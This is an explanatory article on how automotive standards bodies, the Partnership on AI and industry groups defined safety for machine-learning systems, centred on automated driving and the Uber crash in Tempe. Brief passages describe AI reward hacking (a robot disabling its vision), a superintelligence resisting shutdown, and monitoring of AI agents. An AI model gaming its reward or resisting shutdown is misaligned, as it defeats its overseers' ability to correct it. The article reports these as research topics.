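# How Industry Groups and Standards Bodies Defined AI Safety Through Automated Driving

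## What "safe" meant for cars and for AI in the 2010s

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while engaged. These systems depend on machine learning, especially to recognise what their cameras and other sensors pick up. Their developers therefore had to work out what it means for such a system to be safe and what counts as evidence that it is.

Between 2016 and 2023, three quite different efforts took up that question. The Partnership on AI, a forum for discussion, worked on safety-critical AI. In 2019, eleven companies published the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*. UL, which writes safety standards and tests products against them, developed UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. When this work began, "safe" had a settled meaning among car engineers and a newer, looser one among AI researchers.

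### The car engineer's definition

The reference text for electronics in cars was ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It adapts IEC 61508, an older standard for all industries, to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The first edition (2011) covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kg. The second (2018) added trucks, buses and motorcycles and remains in force, though ISO marked it for revision in July 2024.

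*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions, which build on one another. Harm is physical injury or damage to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. A hazardous event is a hazard combined with an operational situation, so brake failure in a garage and brake failure on a downhill bend are two hazardous events involving the same hazard. Severity is an estimate of how much harm such an event could do to one or more people, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that people would judge unacceptable in the context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

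The phrase about societal moral concepts matters because the definitions give no figure for the risk that society will accept. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that in practice engineers rate each hazard by the probability of exposure to it, how far the driver could control it, and how severe the outcome might be. The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or the label "QM" where ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how rigorous development and testing must be, with D the strictest. A fault that slams on the brakes at motorway speed rates badly on all three factors, while one that leaves the cabin light on does not, since any driver can cope with it.

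Slides from the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, list as a strength of this method that its rating, unlike the equivalent rating in IEC 61508, does not depend on how often components fail. One limitation is that engineers assess hazards one at a time and deem the system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to work out the net risk of the whole system. It also does not require a comparison with human driving, which is the basis of the positive risk balance criterion.

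### Failing without a fault

All this assumes that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO (2011) excluded the "nominal performance" of systems from the scope of the first edition, even for functions such as braking and adaptive cruise control. The assumption is reasonable enough for a brake controller, but much less so for a system that has to interpret a street scene. A camera that is working perfectly can still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Koopman and Widen list other everyday causes of such errors: a radar pulse that produces no return, an object hidden behind another, and noise in the signal.

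The remedy was a separate document, ISO 21448. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, it was originally planned as Part 14 of ISO 26262 but was split off because it was seriously delaying that standard's revision. The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), added a second term alongside functional safety. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes faults already covered by ISO 26262. ISO intended the document for functions that rely on complex sensors for situational awareness.

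The full standard came three years later. In its introduction, ISO (2022) asks for the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, when the designers left out something the vehicle needed to handle, or in performance, when the technology cannot do what the specification requires. It may stay harmless for years until a particular circumstance, called a "triggering condition", makes the vehicle behave dangerously. Developers therefore have to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of, and keep reducing the number of unknown scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen note that this approach still assumes that the specification is complete enough before the vehicle goes on sale.

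### Levels, operating limits and the safety case

How much this matters depends on how much of the driving the vehicle does. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first published a scale for measuring that in January 2014, and US regulators adopted it in their policy in September 2016. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), briefly describes the scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the technology assists a driver, who must watch the road throughout. From Level 3, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person when operating within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no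 such limits.

Those limits are called the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for. The US Department of Transportation introduced the term in its September 2016 policy and asked that an ODD include a speed range, road types, a geographic area and environmental conditions. In 2018, for example, Uber's test cars in Arizona ran only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage off the mapped routes, but the person in the driver's seat was responsible for keeping to the weather limits.

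Car engineers also took up the safety case, which other industries had already used. Koopman and Widen trace the definition in UL 4600 to Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard. Under this definition, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for "a given application in a given operating environment". ISO 26262 uses a narrower definition, in which the argument covers only functional safety and the evidence comes from development documents. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists, describes how a safety case combines many design and test documents into one account that people can use to make decisions about risk. A safety case must include an explanation of why the steps a company took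 were enough, while a completed checklist is proof only that the company took them.

### Where machine learning strains the scheme

Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every combination of lighting, clothing and posture, so developers train neural networks on examples instead. The requirement "detect pedestrians" is clear to a person, but a network receives only pixels, and Troubitsyna and colleagues call the mapping between the requirement and the pixels an open challenge. A large network may have hundreds of millions of weights, which store what it has learned, and engineers cannot read them the way they read source code.

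That undercuts the checks on which ISO 26262 relies. Borg and colleagues reviewed the research literature, held a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts, and concluded that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs", or deep neural networks. The standard calls for code inspection, but a network's code reveals almost nothing about its behaviour. It also calls for structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised. Almost any single image exercises nearly all the code of a neural network, so a perfect coverage score does not show which images it will get wrong. The workshops covered only one country's industry, but the mismatch follows from the text of the standard and would be the same anywhere. Borg and colleagues recommended that carmakers borrow from aerospace and assure the system around the network, for instance with a "safety cage"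 that supervises it and with simulated test cases.

Removing the driver complicates the ASIL rating, which rates a hazard lower if a driver can bring the car back under control. Without a driver, a developer can give every hazard the worst controllability score, but this only raises the rigour required and does not settle what will do the driver's job. Drivers also used their judgement to keep vehicles within their limits. A driverless ADS must itself detect that it is leaving its ODD and respond safely, sometimes at very short notice.

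### What AI researchers meant

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the best-known statement of what worried people who thought about advanced AI. He imagined a machine far more capable than people at almost everything, whose makers had specified its goal slightly wrongly. He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so such a machine might do immense harm in pursuit of something as innocuous as making paper clips. The machine would not have malfunctioned, and in that respect the problem resembles a SOTIF problem more than a functional-safety one. But the stakes were the survival of humanity, and there was no record of past accidents from which to estimate a probability.

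Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately worked on a smaller scale. The six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that talk of superintelligent agents tended towards speculation without precision, and that one could discuss accidents productively in terms of the machine learning of the day. By an accident they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real system. They described five problems with the help of an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

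- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to get its work done.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can check only a few of its decisions, and from those it must learn to bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones.
- **Safe exploration:** while it tries out ways of mopping, it must never put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
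- **Distributional shift:** habits that served it well in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is a problem because the right objective takes too many resources to check often. Problems with exploration and distributional shift arise from the learning process.

*Concrete Problems* considers, for example, how to keep a robot from causing side effects. An obvious way is to penalize it for changing its surroundings, for instance in proportion to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room and its initial state. But the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. One could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really being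 passive. Amodei and colleagues offered such ideas as starting points for experiments. *Concrete Problems* has no counterpart to the ASIL and no test for deciding whether a finished product is safe enough to release.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated environments and tested two learning algorithms in them. Both did well by the reward they could observe, but failed on the problems where that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. This was unsurprising, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling those problems.

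AI safety overlaps somewhat with the car standards. A robot that breaks vases has an insufficient specification, and distributional shift is close to what happens when a car leaves its ODD. Yet the two communities approached safety differently, and Troubitsyna and colleagues found that their approaches still diverged in 2024. Even within AI, the meaning of "safety" remained unsettled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, then presents the five problems as its landmark list, although Amodei and colleagues had framed them so that they did not depend on such scenarios. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that some of general software safety engineering applies to AI but is not sufficient for it.

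### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death in the United States in a crash with a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). Uber's developmental automated driving system (ADS) was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

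The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The NTSB used data from Uber to reconstruct how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
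| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that people away from a crosswalk had the goal of crossing. It could infer a goal only by tracking them steadily as pedestrians.

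The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but it did not respond for the next second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay, which they called action suppression, because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It applied whenever avoiding a collision needed a deceleration above 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. The operator was meant to step in during the delay. If she did not, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

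The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems, so Volvo's functions shut down whenever the ADS was engaged. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result look better than it should, but closed-course tests of the same model by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also suggested that the factory system would have helped.

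The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, and there was little evidence of any here, since the delay in braking was part of the design. SOTIF describes the case better. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the missing goal for jaywalkers was an insufficiency of specification. Distributional shift, the nearest of the five AI problems, fits less well because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, which Uber had trained them for.

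The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. But the investigators thought the company should have foreseen this inattention. Research on automation consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and that their monitoring gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. Yet five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

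Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also did that job. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

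Uber suspended its road tests the next day. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time.

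Officials in Pennsylvania told the investigators that the crash had significantly influenced the state's July 2018 guidance on testing. Arizona had not changed its rules for cars with an operator on board by the time the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. There were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the agency require the assessments and review them. Among the industry's own efforts, the NTSB mentioned UL 4600, a standard for finished Level 4 and 5 systems that was still awaiting approval. It did not expect the standard to provide comprehensive guidance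 on testing.

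## The Partnership on AI's work on safety-critical AI, 2016 to 2026

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, about eighteen months before Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that the non-profit would be a forum for open discussion and would draw up best practices on difficult ethical questions. Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five companies would have a seat on a ten-member board and that the group did not intend to lobby governments. Xconomy noted in *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* that the founders had promised funding for several years but had not disclosed the amount.

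According to the Partnership on AI's *About Us* page, Apple was also among the founding companies, and six directors from non-profit organisations joined the board in 2017. New partners that year included Intel, Sony, UNICEF, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom directed, also joined that year and chose to concentrate on safety-critical AI. It had already written papers with DeepMind on how to stop a learning system from resisting human interruption. The theme therefore attracted people worried about advanced AI in general as well as those worried about particular machines.

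Safety-critical AI was the first of the Partnership's six "thematic pillars". The founders wrote that AI could improve results and cut costs in areas such as healthcare and transportation, and could prevent thousands of needless deaths. They also wrote that where AI supplements or replaces human decisions, it must be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people it affects. They promised studies and best practices for using AI in safety-critical areas, but did not define "safe". They put systems that help drivers avoid crashes under a different pillar, on collaboration between people and AI.

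### The working group and its charter

The Partnership on AI's Safety-Critical AI working group first met on 24 May 2018, at Microsoft in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the EFF, and Ashish Kapoor, a principal researcher at Microsoft. Partnership staff suggested three projects in the launch notice, *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018): a toolkit for engineers who design safety-critical systems, an assessment of existing systems to establish best practices, and a push for more open-source collaboration. The notice does not mention the Tempe crash, which had happened two months earlier.

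The group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, divides the question of how to make AI and machine learning safe into a short-term and a longer-term problem. The short-term problem is to make systems behave safely in uncertain and possibly hostile surroundings, and the charter names medicine, transportation, engineering and computer security as applications for this work. The longer-term problem is to build "social and technical foundations" for AI that is predictable, trustworthy and consistent with the ethics, needs and expectations of the people it affects.

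The first of the more specific questions that follow is "Who defines what it means for a technology to be safe?" The working group treated the definition as unsettled, whereas a car engineer working to ISO 26262 could take it from the standard and start rating hazards. The group also asked how the creators of AI choose which constraints to build into a system, and how much say users and regulators should have in that choice. It asked what measurements would be sufficient to show that a system was safe, and whether publishing them might motivate others to work on safety. Certification, training and safety factors (the engineer's margin between expected load and breaking point) appear only as things whose role the group should consider.

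The charter has no definition of safety, no level of acceptable risk and no deadline. Its possible deliverables are best practices, datasets, benchmarks, test environments, contests, statements of principle, and risk models for specific categories of AI system. This was reasonable for a newly formed discussion group, but it meant that almost any later work on AI safety would fit the charter.

### SafeLife

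By late 2019 Eckersley was working at the Partnership itself, and the programme had its first substantial product, a benchmark called SafeLife. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presented a simulated world for testing agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. It tests whether an agent can do its job without damaging things that nobody told it to protect, as the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* did when it broke the vase. Earlier test environments were mostly small and hand-made, so an agent might pass by fitting itself to one layout. SafeLife automatically generates as many levels as a researcher needs.

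The world is a grid that runs on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. All other cells stay as they are. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread chaotically, so a small disturbance can have large effects some distance away.

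The agent moves in four directions and can add or remove single live cells next to it. It earns three points for each live cell it creates on a blue goal square and one for each red cell it clears, and it loses those points if its work is undone. Reaching the exit earns one more point. Green patterns, often fragile, lie near the goals, and the agent neither gains nor loses points for disturbing them. Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately left them out of the reward because a real task has more possible side effects than anyone can list, and an agent that avoids only the listed ones has not learned to avoid side effects in general.

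To score the damage, the software needs to know what would have happened without the agent. It runs a copy of the level with no agent acting, for as many steps as the agent took, and then records the next 1,000 states. It also records the 1,000 states that follow the agent's own run. Taking many states instead of one evens out oscillation and random growth. For each type of cell, the software then computes a density at every square *x*:

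ρ(*x*) = *k*(*x*) / 1,000

Here *k*(*x*) is the number of recorded states in which that type of cell occupies the square. The side-effect score is the "earth mover's distance" between the two density maps, which is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other if the densities were heaps of soil. Moving one unit by *d* squares counts as tanh(*d*/5) of work, or about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Creating or destroying a unit counts as 1. On a level without random elements, an agent that disturbs nothing scores zero.

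Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained some agents on the reward alone. For the others, they subtracted a penalty, λ, for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level, excluding the goals and the agent's own cell. Each agent then played 100 fixed levels of each type ten times on a 26-by-26 grid. The results below are averages, expressed as shares of the most an agent could have completed or damaged.

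| Task | Penalty λ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static level | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| Create patterns, static level | 1.0 | 42% | 21% |
| Create patterns, static level | 1.5 | 26% | 13% |
| Remove patterns, static level | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| Remove patterns, static level | 1.0 | 70% | 19% |
| Remove patterns, static level | 2.0 | 53% | 10% |
| Remove patterns, random growth nearby | 0 | 76% | 28% |
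| Remove patterns, random growth nearby | 0.5 | 70% | 23% |
| Remove patterns, random growth nearby | 1.0 | 29% | 10% |
| Remove patterns, random growth nearby | 1.5 | 1% | 1% |

The agents without a penalty learned their tasks but did a lot of damage. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, only because they stopped wandering, and after that they became more skilful but no safer. On static levels, a penalty of 1.0 was a fair compromise. However, results varied widely between levels, and the standard deviation of the 35% figure was 23 percentage points.

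The penalty worked badly wherever the surroundings changed by themselves. Because it measured change from the starting state, it penalized the agent for growth the agent had not caused, and the agent began destroying that growth to return the grid to its original state. On the removal levels with random growth, a penalty of only 0.5 raised the disturbance of the random yellow patterns from 9%, about the score when an agent touches nothing, to 91%. *Concrete Problems* had predicted this fault in such penalties. In a third test, the agents only had to reach the exit, past fragile green oscillators and robust yellow patterns that would regrow after any damage. A penalty of 0.1 cut the share of agents that reached the exit from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to the green patterns.

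The paper mentions a car once, in a footnote about baselines. In that example, an agent is driving and judges its side effects against what would happen if it did nothing from the previous moment on. It might conclude that letting go of the wheel would be least disruptive.

Other researchers used SafeLife to test and train their own systems. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used it to test a method that makes an agent preserve its ability to pursue an auxiliary goal. SafeLife was a harder test than *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which had offered a handful of preset levels with one side effect in each. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate "safety agent" meant to carry over to other tasks. The Partnership had found a way to measure success on one problem in one toy world, but the score has no pass mark, and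 nobody could use it to decide whether a medical device or a car was fit for use.

### The AI Incident Database

The programme's second product, the AI Incident Database, records real-world failures. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, launched it with the Partnership's support in 2020, and a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Reports about the same event share one incident number. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers from May through July 2026, which brought the total to 1,618.

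Driving incidents are well represented in the AI Incident Database. One entry concerns a Tesla that went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, reportedly with Autopilot engaged. It hit a parked car, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver admitted he had been distracted. In 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company said it would appeal. Another entry concerns a 71-year-old pedestrian who died in October 2026 while crossing a motorway in Vallejo, California. The driver reportedly told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving was engaged. Both products are driver-assistance systems, so neither case involved an ADS.

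Some of the AI Incident Database's entries about driverless cars involve no crash. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo taxi and demanded the passenger's contact details. The car stayed where it was, and the database describes her as feeling unsafe and trapped. This would hardly count as harm under ISO 26262, and the system had not malfunctioned. Engineers can use such entries to find kinds of trouble that their hazard analysis missed.

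The database is much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. Atherton explains that incidents can enter it long after they happened, and that each batch reflects what the editors were working through. Partly for that reason, the summer 2026 batch included a number of autonomous-vehicle incidents, along with a cluster of reports from Kosovo. A list of incidents also can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out the journeys on which nothing happened.

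### From publishing research to monitoring agents

After 2020 the programme shifted its focus to the people who produce AI research and large models. Its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations for anticipating harm before publishing results. According to the programme's page, Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed the recommendations in an editorial, and Meta cited the paper when it released its language model OPT-175B in 2022. The citation shows that Meta's researchers had read the recommendations, but not whether they released the model differently as a result. Also in 2022, the Partnership and two research institutes, CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute, brought conference organisers together with ethics researchers to examine how ethics reviews of machine-learning papers were working.

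The *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* followed in 2023, shortly before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that other companies adapt to many uses. *Agents of Change*, a 2025 Partnership on AI post, describes the guidance as the first such framework to account for both open releases, in which anyone can download the model, and closed ones. The guidance addresses the companies that provide models, which moved the programme some way from its original theme. A safety case concerns a given application in a given environment, but a company that releases a foundation model may not know how others will apply it.

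By 2025 the Partnership had a team called simply "AI Safety", and its subject was AI agents, systems that carry out actions through software tools as well as producing text. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published that September, had thirteen authors, including staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. They argued for automated monitors that follow an agent as it works, flag anything abnormal, and either stop it or call in a person. How strong the monitoring should be depends on three things:

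- **Stakes:** an agent that alters critical code needs closer watching than one that schedules meetings.
- **Reversibility:** a company cannot easily take back a payment or a sent message, but an error in a test environment does no lasting damage.
- **Affordances:** an agent that chooses its own tools and remembers past sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

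The paper cited safety-critical industries as evidence that detecting failures early reduces harm. This was the closest the programme came to the charter's aim of applying lessons from one field to another. The paper also acknowledged that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor will either overwhelm people with alerts or miss important failures. Uber's engineers had faced a similar trade-off with their braking delay.

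A fuller framework for monitoring agents was still "forthcoming" in December 2025, when the Partnership on AI announced a European steering committee. In February 2026, chief executive Rebecca Finlay presented two papers on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are as trustworthy as their makers claim, at a summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026). Another report, which the Partnership on AI featured on its home page in November 2026, found that the software frameworks used to build agents do not consistently produce the records that companies need to monitor them. Without such records, the real-time detection that the 2025 report recommends has little data to analyze.

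### How much of this was about driving

Very little of the programme's work was about automated driving. None of its main publications is about vehicles, and driving comes up mainly as an example or as a source of incidents. The engineers' toolkit and the assessment of existing safety-critical systems, both proposed at the launch, would have been the natural places to cover driving, but neither is among the achievements listed on the programme's page. The programme did produce a benchmark, a dataset and several sets of recommended practices, which addressed the charter's more general items. Foundation models and agents were the only categories of AI system to get their own guidance, and the charter had named neither.

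The Partnership on AI's membership helps explain this. No carmaker appears on the list of more than 100 partners on its old website or on the list in its *Annual Report 2025*. Google's sister company Waymo and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox operate driverless taxis, but neither is a partner in its own name.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had the most direct interest in driving. It joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member. When the Partnership on AI introduced the company, it mentioned Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, and the safety report Apollo had published that July. Baidu's AI leaders were to join the working groups, but the company left in 2020. Intel, which then owned the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, stayed, but the Partnership on AI's *Intel* profile describes its contribution as advice on AI and computer chips. Both companies worked on car safety outside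 the Partnership, helping to write *Safety First for Automated Driving* in 2019.

The Partnership's clearest link to the car standards is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which joined in May 2019. In a press release, UL declared a particular interest in the safety-critical working group and said its standards team was drafting UL 4600 with other collaborators, but it did not mention any role for the Partnership in the drafting (Underwriters Laboratories, 2019). The connection outlasted the working group. McGregor later helped to start the Digital Safety Research Institute at the UL Research Institutes, according to his AI Incident Database biography. The two organizations shared people and interests, but there is no sign that the Partnership's discussions shaped the standard.

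### Whether a forum can change its members

Doubts about the Partnership's structure arose soon after it was founded. When the first non-profit partners joined, Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* raised the question of how much influence they would have where good practice conflicted with the companies' business interests. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined in 2019 but wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards to go with them.

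Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leadership, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not found the Partnership changing member companies' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would support one. VentureBeat (2020) noted that the members included Amazon and Microsoft, among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as well as organisations that had campaigned against it, such as the EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Partnership had published educational material on the technology but took no position on its use.

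Terah Lyons, then executive director, replied that the organisation had only two years of programme work behind it and that changing industry practice takes time. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the problem internally, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

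Baidu's departure the same year is weaker evidence for the critics. IndiaAI reported that the company cited financial constraints and said it was discussing a renewal, at a time of rising tension between the United States and China. Neither Baidu nor the EFF is on the 2025 list, but their absence does not prove that either was protesting.

The Partnership explains its independence in more detail. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, the main corporate donations are not earmarked for particular projects, and directors do not decide what a project concludes. If these rules work as described, they make it harder for a company to suppress a recommendation it dislikes, but they do not make companies follow recommendations. The Partnership had 142 partners in June 2026, according to its *Our Partners* page,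 which mentions adopting recommendations as one of several ways to take part.

Some members have adopted the Partnership's recommendations. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's timeline for its tenth anniversary, includes Google DeepMind's adoption in 2022 of recommendations on hiring people to label data, and reports from sixteen organisations in 2024 on how they had applied a framework for AI-generated media. This is more than Access Now found in 2020, but it is the Partnership's own account. Neither example concerns safety-critical systems. For the next decade, the Partnership plans a public "Progress Hub", where companies and others will report what they are doing, and an annual study of whether those actions have had results. Finlay's staff present the two as evidence that commitments "are being kept". Organisations will report by invitation, and the Partnership has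 announced no penalty for those that do not report.

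## The 2019 white paper Safety First for Automated Driving

*Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019) is a white paper by eleven companies on how to design and test an automated driving system (ADS). The companies were Baidu and Intel; the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and FCA US (the American arm of Fiat Chrysler); the suppliers Aptiv, Continental and Infineon; and the mapping company HERE. They began work in autumn 2018 and published the paper on 2 July 2019. According to slides that its authors later presented under the same title, 60 safety specialists wrote its 157 pages.

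Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, summarised what they called widely known methods for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and hoped that an industry standard would follow. Each company reserved the right to choose its own standards and processes, and Wood and colleagues wrote that the paper should not be read as a minimum or maximum requirement. The companies' joint press release (Intel, *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving*) also called the framework non-binding, but advertised it as a system of traceability that proves automated vehicles to be "safer than the average driver". The white paper contains no such proof for any vehicle, and Wood and colleagues wrote that their approach did not define a complete and safe product.

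### Positive risk balance

The paper's overall goal is a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving should cause less total harm than human driving. The idea came from an ethics commission that Alexander Dobrindt, who headed Germany's transport ministry (BMVI), appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, and he and Dobrindt presented its 20 guidelines in June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Under the second rule in the BMVI Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the state may license automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission also found that automated driving becomes an ethical imperative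 if it causes fewer accidents than people do.

Wood and colleagues turned this condition for a licence into a design goal. An automated driving system (ADS) should be better than the average human driver in the same operational design domain (ODD) at avoiding serious events, such as collisions and running off the road, or making them less severe. The comparison includes the moments just before and after a handover, since automation can affect how people drive once they take the wheel again.

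A balance is a sum, so gains in one place can pay for losses in another. Suppose that *h*ᵢ is the harm per kilometre that human drivers cause in situations of type *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the harm the ADS causes in them. The balance is positive if

Σ *a*ᵢ < Σ *h*ᵢ

and this can hold even if *a*ᵢ is greater than *h*ᵢ for some situations. Wood and colleagues accepted that openly. They thought a "slightly negative safety balance" might be tolerable in rare, improbable scenarios as long as the total stayed positive, but they did not say how slight or how rare. A net total also hides who bears the risk, an objection that became more pressing once driverless cars were on the streets.

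The positive balance is also loosely defined. The commission wrote of harm, while the white paper's glossary describes a positive balance as including fewer crashes on average. A system that crashed half as often as human drivers but killed more people would meet the glossary's description but not the commission's.

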